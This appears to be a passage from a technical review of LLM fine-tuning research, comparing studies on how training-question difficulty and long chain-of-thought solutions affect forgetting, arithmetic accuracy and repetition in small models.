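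More complex versions of the theory add parameters. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes one in which some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. Kordi and colleagues tried several such versions but kept the simplest version of the theory, because one with four parameters placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. Its difficulty rankings hardly changed when they used only a random quarter of the models. Two newer Qwen3 models not used in the estimates also scored lower on questions with higher estimated difficulty.

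### The experiment

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten bins of equal size, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest).

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models used to rank them | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| BBH | Many kinds of reasoning puzzle | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 |
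| MATH | Level 5 competition problems only | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice in 14 subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 |

The researchers trained seven instruction-tuned models, four from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and three from the Llama 3 family with 1 to 8 billion. In each run, they used SFT to update all of a model's weights on a single bin for five epochs, then tested the model on the other nine bins. The result for each test bin is the model's accuracy after this training minus its accuracy before, so a negative number means forgetting. All the bins in a dataset are the same size, so the number of examples can't explain why one bin does more harm than another.

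Models generally did best on bins close in difficulty to the one they trained on, and a wide enough gap in either direction could push accuracy below the model's score before training. On BBH, training Qwen2.5 14B on the hardest bins lowered its accuracy on easy questions below that starting score. On MMLU-Pro, training it on the easiest bin helped on neighboring bins, but performance dropped quickly from bin 5 upward. ARC scores barely moved, whichever bin the model trained on. On GSM8K, training on one level helped moderately on others for the Qwen2.5 models, but the Llama models showed no such transfer for most bins. These patterns broadly held at every model size.

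An earlier project, *Easy2Hard-Bench*, estimated difficulty from the performance of both people and models. According to Kordi and colleagues, its training experiments also showed that transfer was best between questions of similar difficulty.

### Other explanations for the losses

The BBH result is the clearest evidence so far that training only on hard questions can damage performance on easy ones, but part of it may come from the upper and lower limits on scores. A model that starts at 98% on the easiest bin can gain at most 2 points there but lose far more, while a model that starts near zero on the hardest bin can hardly lose anything. Almost any disruptive training would therefore tend to produce losses on easy bins and gains on hard ones. It is fairer to compare models trained on different bins but tested on the same one, and training on a nearby bin still shows an advantage in that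 comparison.

Difficulty also overlaps with subject. BBH combines many unrelated tasks, and its easiest bin includes short logical expressions such as "( not True ) and True and False". If other tasks dominate the hardest bin, training on that bin and testing on the easiest one changes the task as well as the difficulty. MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, has the same problem. On GSM8K, which is much more uniform, the Qwen2.5 models did transfer between levels but the Llama models mostly did not, so a change of subject can't be the whole explanation.

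The training answers may matter as much as the questions. For BBH, the answers were labels such as "False" or "B", with no reasoning. For MATH, Kordi and colleagues first used the dataset's own solutions, but training on them significantly lowered every model's accuracy. So they replaced these solutions with correct ones sampled from Qwen2.5 14B or Llama 3.1 8B. Problems that the sampling model never solved would have kept their original solutions, and most of those problems are presumably in the hardest bins. Training on those bins could then lower accuracy more even if difficulty itself had no effect.

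The evaluation cut off every answer at 256 tokens. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights wrote nearly 400 tokens on average for level 5 problems. A model's MATH score must therefore depend partly on how short its answers are.

Many of the bins are also very small, so differences between scores are uncertain. By the cautious formula, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points on a GSM8K bin for scores near 80%, about 8 points on a MuSR bin for scores near 50%, and only 2 points on an MMLU-Pro bin. Models also train for fewer steps on small bins. With eight examples per step, five epochs take about 50 steps on a MuSR bin, 73 on an ARC bin and 750 on an MMLU-Pro bin. ARC scores may have barely changed because the models trained so little. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because models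 learned nothing measurable from bins of fewer than 55 examples, and the MuSR bins are not much larger.

Chance is unlikely to explain the BBH losses, because each BBH bin has 525 questions and the losses appeared in nearly every case where a model was trained on a harder bin and tested on an easier one. But training on a random sample of BBH questions might have caused losses too, and no such control was run.

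### How well answer length tracks difficulty

Kordi and colleagues also used rank correlation to compare their difficulty scores with simpler proxies. A correlation of 1 means two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

| Proxy | Dataset | Correlation with model-based difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
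| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | GPQA-Extended | −0.17 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The correlation of 0.56 in mathematics is uncertain, because a caption in the same paper describes answer length as negatively correlated with difficulty throughout. If 0.56 is right, length is a useful but rough guide to difficulty in mathematics. About 52% of the questions in the top quarter for answer length would also be in the top quarter for difficulty, assuming that length and difficulty follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling. With MMLU-Pro's correlation of −0.28, only about 14% would be, compared with 25% for a random draw. A developer who chose the MMLU-Pro questions with the longest answers would therefore get easier questions than by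 choosing at random.

However, "answer length" here means the number of characters in the dataset's reference answer. The length of a multiple-choice answer, which may be a single phrase, is a poor measure of how much reasoning the question needs. The Logics-STEM rule used the length of a teacher's full chain of thought, which is closer to the worked solutions in MATH. The negative correlations therefore don't show that the rule picked easy science questions, only that a link found in mathematics may not hold in other subjects, which supplied about half of the Logics-STEM data. Anyone who wants a mixture of difficulties should check the proxy in each subject before sampling by it.

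School level is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. ARC's hardest bin includes a question labeled third-grade about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films falls in the easiest bin of its dataset. Asking a model to judge difficulty also produces errors. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that language models struggled to identify the hard questions in a large reading and writing test, and that GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than test-takers' results showed.

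### The case for easy data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about transfer from easy questions to hard ones. They were interested in how to train models on problems too hard for people to label reliably. Their main measure compares three accuracies on hard test questions:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

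To measure how well easy data substitutes for hard data, divide the accuracy gained by training on easy data by the accuracy gained by training on hard data, with both gains measured from the model's accuracy with no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, easy data has recovered 80% of the gap. With Llama 2 70B, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100%. The result held for several measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

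Most of those experiments involved little or no training in the usual sense. In the main method, the researchers put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the weights alone, so the model could not forget anything. In another, they trained a small classifier on top of the frozen model, and in the third they fine-tuned added weights on 160 examples. With fine-tuning, the results for ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA (a set of yes-or-no trivia questions) stayed in the 70–100% range, but easy data seemed to transfer less well to the hard problems in GSM8K. On GSM8K problems of all difficulties together, easy data did as well as hard data.

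Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. But the benefit shrinks as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grows. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Kordi and colleagues note that this decline agrees with their own results.

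### The case for hard data

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) studied reinforcement learning in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They had each model attempt every training question five or ten times, ranked the questions by success rate, and trained the model on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth, or on a random tenth. The table shows the gains on GSM8K in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
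|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), explains why easy questions did so little. The model makes G attempts at a question, and each receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. With two correct attempts out of eight, a correct one gets 0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. For a model that solves a question with probability p, the chance of a useful group is

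$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If a model has probability p of solving a question, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is over 99% when p is 0.5, but only 34% when p is 0.95 or 0.05, and 4% when p is 0.005. Hard questions are useful only if the model sometimes solves them. Pikus and colleagues found that during Qwen3-4B's training on GSM8K, 34.1% of groups of attempts were useful for the hardest tenth of questions, compared with 3.7% for the easiest tenth.

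These gains may not reflect new mathematical ability. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on grade-school problems, so it must have started below 61%, although the smaller Qwen3-8B solves 97% of the competition problems in MATH500. Many of the 14B model's failures before training were probably answers in the wrong format or cut off at the length limit. A question can then rank as "hard" because of such a fault, and training on it corrects the fault on easy and hard questions alike.

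A difficulty estimate based on five attempts also depends partly on luck. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem will fail all five attempts 17% of the time. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested four models on GSM8K and MATH. Of the problems that a model failed in all six sampled attempts, a different way of generating answers solved between 10.3% and 22.9% using the same amount of computing.

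Pikus and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B models on 15 AIME problems. Only the model trained on the hardest tenth beat the untrained one, with a pass@8 of 40.0% against 33.3%, a difference of one problem. More importantly for forgetting, they did not break down their GSM8K test scores by difficulty, so the models may have become worse at some easy problems despite the large average gains.

### When hard problems are out of reach

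Because GRPO depends on success rates, very small models may benefit from training without hard problems. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* compared training on MATH levels 1 to 3 with training on all five levels, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Leaving out the hard problems cut the number of training steps by more than half. It also raised accuracy on the whole test from 18.7% to 21.5% for the smallest model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for the middle one, but made almost no difference for the largest. Only the smallest model's gain is more than two standard errors.

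The 1.5-billion-weight model's gain on level 4 problems is less than two standard errors, so it only modestly supports the idea that hard problems interfered with learning. The 3-billion-weight model did better on level 1 when its training included the hard problems (75.8% against 70.9%). The difference is about 12 questions and could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that hard problems damaged the model's skill on easier ones.

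The reward system in this study may have made hard problems unusually disruptive. It deducted 6 points for a missing final answer but only 2.3 for a wrong answer to a level 5 problem. If all of a model's attempts at a problem failed but only some lacked an answer, GRPO still updated the model, and the update favored giving an answer, even a wrong one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no readable answer on 18.1% of level 5 problems. Under Pikus and colleagues' simpler rewards, a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on training.

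In the same study, replacing MATH with GSM8K altogether had a larger effect. On MATH problems with numerical answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K and about 39% after training on either MATH set. The 3-billion-parameter model also gained, but the smallest model lost about 4 to 6 points. The GSM8K runs also made two passes through the data instead of one and used a learning rate more than three times as high, so difficulty was not the only difference.

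### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, which Kordi and colleagues found to be only weakly related to difficulty for models. If school-grade labels are unrelated to model difficulty, then "easy" and "hard" training sets contain the same range of difficulty for the model and should produce similar results. But this can't explain all of the conflict, because Hase and colleagues also report similar results with a measure based on model loss.

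Training methods matter too. A few examples in a prompt can activate existing knowledge without overwriting anything, whereas five epochs of SFT on bare answers can change how a model responds to every question. GRPO learns from the model's own attempts and gets little from questions the model almost always or almost never solves. This also explains how hard problems could help in Pikus and colleagues' experiments and hinder in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*. Phi-4 reached 92% on GSM8K after training only on problems that it had initially solved less than a quarter of the time, so those problems were within its reach. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model never got above 15% on level 5 of MATH.

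The starting model can change the result even when the measure and the method stay the same. In Kordi and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, Qwen2.5 and Llama models went through the same training, but transfer between difficulty levels occurred mostly in the Qwen2.5 models. In Pikus and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker on GSM8K and gained almost as much from the easiest tenth of the problems as from the hardest. Hase and colleagues used a base model without instruction tuning, and such a model could gain a lot just from seeing how to answer. An instruction-tuned model has already made most of those gains and has more ability to lose.

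Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether training on easy data helps on hard questions, and Pikus and colleagues measured average accuracy. Neither result rules out the losses on easy questions that Kordi and colleagues found on BBH.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that training data should cover a range of difficulties, but they trained on only one bin at a time. They could have tested whether easy questions prevent the losses by training on about 120 questions from each MMLU-Pro bin, a mixture the same size as a single bin. The random samples in Pikus and colleagues' experiments come closest to such a mixture. On GSM8K, training on them produced between 86% and 98% of the gain from training on the hardest tenth, so including easier problems reduced the gain only modestly.

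## Long worked solutions and lost arithmetic in small models

The long solutions that come with hard questions might harm a student model even if the questions themselves do not. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Through the Valley* by training small models on mathematics problems that they had not selected for difficulty, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 that ran to thousands of tokens. At first every model got worse, and most also got worse at plain arithmetic.

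### Nine models and six amounts of data

Luo and colleagues started from nine instruction-tuned models: five from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion, and Google's Gemma-3-1B. From a public collection of about 225,000 problems, they took one correct DeepSeek-R1 solution per problem and discarded the few longer than 16,384 tokens. They fine-tuned each model separately on 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 220,000 examples. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, a somewhat easier American competition with 40 questions.

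After 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B had fallen from 24% to about 6%. Even the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, dropped from 50% to 45%. With more data, the larger models recovered quickly. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000. By then, Qwen2.5-1.5B had only just passed its starting score. The smallest models had not recovered after 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, compared with 14% before training, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, compared with 24%.

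Some of these changes are small enough to be noise. AIME and AMC have only 70 of the 570 questions but determine two thirds of the average. As a result, a conservative standard error of a difference for a model that averages 50% is nearly 5 points, as large as the 14B model's fall. The 0.5B model's final deficit of 3 points is also only slightly more than its standard error. Gemma's initial fall of about 18 points is around six times its standard error, which is too large to be noise. Chance is also unlikely to explain the other losses, because all nine models fell.

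### More data or larger batches

Luo and colleagues attribute the recovery to the amount of data, but they changed two other settings at the same time. The last two columns below follow from the first three.

| Examples | Passes through the data | Examples per step | Training steps | Solutions seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 | 8 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 16,000 | 4 | 16 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 32 | 4,000 | 128,000 |
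| 64,000 | 3 | 64 | 3,000 | 192,000 |
| 128,000 | 3 | 128 | 3,000 | 384,000 |
| 220,000 | 2 | 128 | about 3,400 | 440,000 |

As the training set grows, the number of steps hardly changes, but the number of examples averaged in each step grows sixteenfold, which cuts the random noise in the gradient to about a quarter. Every run used the same learning rate, so the models with the least data took steps in much noisier directions without a lower learning rate to compensate. This could explain part of the damage after 8,000 examples. A run on 8,000 examples with a lower learning rate would have tested this.

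The variety of the data may also matter less than it seems. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed training at 51,200 steps, with one example per step, and varied how often each example was repeated. Olmo3-7B, an open base model, averaged 17% on two years of AIME and GPQA after one pass through 51,200 long solutions, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. The share of its answers that finished before the token limit also rose, from 24% to around 89%. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model tested, peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

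These were base models with no instruction tuning to lose, so the gains on AIME and GPQA don't contradict the losses that Luo and colleagues found. Kopiczko and colleagues also measured forgetting on MMLU. Both strategies lowered the score, but repeating 200 examples lowered it less than a single pass through a larger set. A student model may therefore need repeated training on long solutions more than it needs a wide variety of them. In the Logics-STEM runs, too, the recovery with more data involved three passes instead of one.

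### A direct test of arithmetic

GSM8K and MATH500 test reading and choice of method as well as calculation. To isolate calculation, Luo and colleagues generated 400 random arithmetic expressions, which a model could solve just by following the order of operations and calculating correctly. Each expression had 5 to 15 operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) on numbers from 1 to 100, and every intermediate result was a whole number. Each model answered every problem four times.

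After training on 8,000 long solutions, most models scored much lower than before. Qwen2.5-7B's average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by "30%". Luo and colleagues do not say whether they mean 30 percentage points or 30% of the starting score. The difference is small for a model that starts at 90%, which would fall to 60% or 63%, but larger for one that starts at 60%, which would fall to 30% or 42%. Even a fall from 60% to 42% would be about five standard errors on 400 problems, so chance does not explain the drop under either reading. The two smallest Llama models showed no sharp fall, but they had solved fewer than 20% of the problems before training. Accuracy gradually recovered with more training data, as it had on the competition problems.

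This is more direct evidence of damage to a basic skill than any MATH500 score in the Logics-STEM experiment, because the test requires little besides that skill and includes each model's score before training. It doesn't show whether the models lost the skill or still had it but failed to use it.

One of the published answers shows what went wrong in detail. The problem was

$$(14 \times 21 \times 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) - 11 + 59 + 71 + 60 = 11{,}440.$$

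Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-3B solved the problem in a few lines. After training on 8,000 long solutions, it reached 11,250 without a mistake and then had to add 59, which the original model had done in one step. The retrained model split the sum in two, gave 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, and went on to a final answer of 11,430. It checked its work three more times and wrote 11,290 each time. It also tried adding the last three numbers first, but got 11,340, which was also wrong, and rejected it. The response ran to more than 5,000 tokens. A version trained on 64,000 solutions checked its work just as often but got the sums right.

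### How errors build up

Luo and colleagues explain the losses in two stages. First, the student picks up the style of long reasoning before it learns to reason that way. They counted an answer as reflective if it contained a phrase such as "double-check" and GPT-4o-mini also judged that the model was reviewing its own work. In the Qwen models, the share of reflective answers on MATH500 rose from below 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 examples. Reflective answers from the 1.5B and 3B models were about 2,000 tokens longer than their non-reflective ones. Some of that gap may exist because harder problems prompt both more checking and longer answers.

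In the second stage, the longer answers give errors more chances to build up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the usual formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the answer, then

$$P(\text{correct after } t \text{ steps}) = p^t.$$

With p = 0.99, the model gets 82% of 20-step answers right, but only 37% of 100-step answers. To keep 82% over 100 steps, it would need p = 0.998, a fifth of the error rate per step. The formula gives roughly the loss observed on the arithmetic test. If Qwen2.5-7B had started at 90% and its answers then contained six times as many steps, its accuracy would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. Token counts are only a rough guide to the number of steps, though, because the new style also uses more words per step.

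The formula leaves out self-correction, which is the main purpose of a long chain of thought. Suppose that later checks catch a share c of the errors. The effective success rate per step is then

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,c.$$

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.8, this gives 0.998, so good checking would completely offset the move from 20 steps to 100. The 3B model in the example checked its work constantly but caught nothing, so its c was zero. This suggests that accuracy falls at first because a little training makes a student's answers longer before its checks work, and then recovers as the checks improve with more training. This would also explain how Qwen2.5-14B could reach 66% with answers that averaged 4,000 tokens. *D-COT* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found an inverted U, in which accuracy rises and then falls as chains of thought get longer, with small models peaking at shorter lengths.

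Mistakes in earlier steps can also make later steps less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. They then inserted wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurately the model handled the next step, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason at length before answering resisted this effect. The 3B model that wrote 11,290 four times seems to have had the same problem, having copied the style of a reasoning model without gaining its resistance to earlier mistakes.

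Even a small model can often get through a long solution if it makes few errors per step. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), sixteen open models followed chains of simple deductions (if A then B) over random symbols, and most could still manage 128 steps. The formula predicts a score of only 28% at that length for a model with 99% accuracy per step. The only small reasoning model that clearly fell below the reliability threshold, a Llama model with 8 billion weights distilled from DeepSeek-R1, still scored 70%, which implies 99.7% accuracy per step. The uncertainty in that score is wide, from 48% to 86%, and following a deduction is easier than adding large numbers.

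Copying a style of reasoning isn't always harmful. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and sorted the solutions by whether they reached the right answer. They then trained student models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on one set or the other. Students that saw only wrong solutions scored 97.7% as high on mathematics tests as those that saw only correct ones, and both groups improved on their starting scores. If wrong solutions help almost as much as right ones, the benefit must come largely from how the solutions are organized. Most of the students were base models, but the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also improved. Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions without its long reasoning mode, so they were probably much shorter than DeepSeek-R1's. The harm to small models in Luo and colleagues' experiments may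 therefore come specifically from the long, self-questioning style.

### Answers that never end

A model can also fail by reaching the token limit before it gives an answer, even if its reasoning contains no errors. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined models fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning from either DeepSeek-R1 or a Google model, whose solutions were shorter. Small models repeated themselves more than large ones, and training on the longer solutions increased the repetition. In a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the DeepSeek solutions, repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers. One answer contained the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times.

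The SFT loss offers a partial explanation. The token that ends an answer occurs once per solution, so it contributes only one of the 5,000 loss terms in a 5,000-token solution. The student therefore gets far more practice at continuing than at stopping. Models that looped were often close to stopping. When Zhang and colleagues checked the probabilities at the end of each repeated block in looping answers, the end token was among the five most likely candidates in 87.5% of cases.

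Luo and colleagues do not report how many of their arithmetic answers hit the limit of 16,384 tokens, but their figures allow an upper estimate. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 3,600 tokens. If the answers that finished before the limit had stayed at 600 tokens, 19% of all answers would have had to run to the limit to produce that average. The other answers also got longer, so the true share was probably lower. Answers that ran to the limit could explain a good part of a 30-point fall in accuracy, but not all of it.

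In still smaller models, long solutions seem to explain most of the loss. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained three students with at most 1 billion weights. They built each teacher by averaging the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in varying proportions, which let them adjust the length of the solutions gradually. They kept only problems that the teacher solved at every setting, so each comparison used the same questions, and question difficulty can't explain any differences between students. Each score is the average of three training runs for one student-teacher pair, tested on 200 MATH500 problems.

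| Students | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 813 |
| Trained on short solutions | 24.3% | 1,218 |
| Trained on long solutions | 13.9% | 4,820 |

Training on long solutions cut accuracy almost in half, even though the short-answer teacher could solve all the training problems briefly. Only about 37% of the long-solution students' answers ended before the limit, which was 7,680 tokens for two students and 3,840 for the third. Dividing their overall accuracy of 13.9% by 37% suggests that about 38% of their finished answers were correct, compared with about 27% for students trained on short solutions. The finished answers probably belonged to easier problems, so this doesn't mean the long-solution students reasoned better. But most of the accuracy gap came from unfinished answers.

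The short solutions also left students below their untrained scores in six of the nine combinations of student and teacher. Some of the loss must therefore come from imitating another model at all, and shortening the solutions alone will not recover that part.

Kim and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then removed a few directions from the added weights, which eliminated most of the long-reasoning style without retraining. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.2% to 47.6%, and the average answer shrank from 3,596 tokens to 353. On MATH500, accuracy rose to 24.7%, still slightly below the untrained score. Cutting answers off at a similar length raised it only to 16.0%, so the change in style helped beyond making answers shorter.

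Reinforcement learning can also shorten answers, because a model earns no reward for an attempt that never reaches a result. Luo and colleagues used GRPO to train three Qwen2.5 models further on about 8,000 MATH problems. Models that had first trained on 8,000 long solutions still scored lower than models that had skipped SFT. Models that had first trained on 128,000 solutions quickly began to write shorter answers and finished with higher scores than either group. Even the 0.5B model did so, although it had been scoring below its original level when the reinforcement learning began.

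### Mixing long and short solutions

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the benefits of long solutions by combining them with short ones. They first tested each kind separately. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, wrote long solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers solved correctly and trained ten students on each set of solutions for two epochs. The last two columns show averages over five tests: GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

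| Student | GSM8K, long | GSM8K, short | Average, long | Average, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.5 | 45.3 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.3 | 49.2 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.8 | 71.7 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.0 | 82.0 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2 | 85.7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4 | 75.5 | 35.2 | 31.5 |
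| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.3 | 92.5 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.9 | 94.3 | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.7 | 91.2 | 58.2 | 54.3 |

Every student with up to 3 billion weights did better with short solutions, and every larger one did better with long ones. On GSM8K, the elementary test, the differences of 6 to 8 points for the three smallest students are at least three standard errors, but those for the two 3B students are small enough to be noise. Knowledge of mathematics also matters. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model specialized in mathematics lost much less from long solutions than the general model of the same size.

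The evaluation method may have widened the gap. Li and colleagues had each student always choose the most likely next token, a setting that Luo and colleagues avoided because it caused heavy repetition in models trained on long answers. Li and colleagues also used a fifth of Luo and colleagues' learning rate, so training probably changed their students less.

Their remedy is Mix Distillation. In its Mix-Long version, a share α of the training solutions is long and the rest are short. They tested a range of α values on Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.2, or one long solution for every four short ones, gave the highest average score. They then used this ratio for both 3B students.

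| Student | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | AMC 2023 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Long | 80.0 | 56.2 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Short | 82.0 | 61.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mixed | 81.4 | 64.7 | 45.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Long | 75.1 | 48.7 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Short | 77.5 | 50.9 | 15.0 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mixed | 79.4 | 53.0 | 22.5 | 35.1 |

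On MATH, the mixture beat short solutions by 3.7 points for the Qwen student and 2.1 for the Llama student. The test appears from the scores to have had 5,000 questions, which would make these gaps almost four and about two standard errors. The 7.5-point gains on AMC are three questions each. On GSM8K, any advantage of the mixture over short solutions alone was small enough to be due to chance. The mixture beat long solutions by 4.3 points for the Llama student, but short solutions alone gave more than half of that gain. The long solutions in the mixture thus seem to help with harder problems without greatly reducing accuracy on easy ones.

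Students trained on long, short and mixed solutions wrote answers averaging 3,385, 576 and 1,249 tokens, respectively. Long solutions were only a fifth of the mixed set, but if the training solutions were about as long as these answers, the long ones supplied about 60% of the set's tokens. A student that wrote a fifth of its answers in the long style and the rest in the short style would average about 1,140 tokens, close to the observed 1,249. The mixture may therefore have taught the student to switch between the two styles as much as to blend them. Li and colleagues favor blending and show an answer that is fairly short but still considers alternatives. The distribution of answer lengths would help settle the question, since switching should produce two separate clusters.

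Another of their results casts doubt on solution length as the reason mixing works. In Mix-Large, a fifth of the solutions came from a teacher with 72 billion weights and the rest from one with 3 billion. Both were ordinary instruction-tuned models that don't reason at length. The Qwen student averaged 45.8%, almost the same as with Mix-Long, although training on either teacher's solutions alone had given less than 40%. Combining two sources evidently helps even when neither contains long reasoning, perhaps because the methods are more varied.

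These results do not show how much a mixture prevents forgetting, because Li and colleagues give no scores for the students before training. Kim and colleagues' scores for untrained models on a subset of MATH500 allow a rough comparison. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 35.1% of those problems before training, while Li and colleagues' versions scored 31.5% on MATH after training on short solutions and 23.0% after training on long ones. Llama-3.2-1B scored higher after training, with 33.4% after short solutions and 28.6% after long ones, compared with 23.3% before. Neither comparison is firm because the questions and sampling settings differed, but the Qwen figures raise the possibility that a student trained on a mixture can outperform students trained on either type of solution alone and still be worse than it was before training.

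Mixing also failed to prevent endless answers in one commercial model. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral's report on a family of small models, the SFT data for the reasoning versions combined short and long solutions. The 3-billion-weight version still became wordy and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. The developers reduced the problem by training it to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only copying the tokens in the text. The report does not give the proportions of the mixture, so a larger share of short solutions might have worked too.

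### Losses in larger models

The boundary at 3 billion weights applies to a choice between two kinds of solution, with particular teachers and about 7,500 problems. Models above that size can lose ability too. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) describes training two Polish models on solutions of different lengths. Training on wordy reasoning raised Bielik-11B's coding score by 131.4% relative to its starting score, but cut PLLuM-8B's by 73% to 96%. The two models differ in more than size, so Bielik's 3 billion extra weights may not explain the different results.

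In *MetaGDPO*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues took three models that could already reason at length and fine-tuned them on LIMO, a set of 817 very hard mathematics problems with long solutions. Unlike Li and colleagues, they report the models' scores before fine-tuning.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
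| Qwen3-8B | 95.10 | 91.13 | 93.8 | 87.2 | 72.71 | 56.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 89.69 | 84.46 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 56.46 | 42.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 77.94 | 67.10 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 43.75 | 33.96 |

All three GSM8K scores fell by at least four standard errors, so training on hard problems lowered grade-school math scores in models with well over 3 billion parameters. But the models also got worse at competition problems, as happened in the short Logics-STEM runs.

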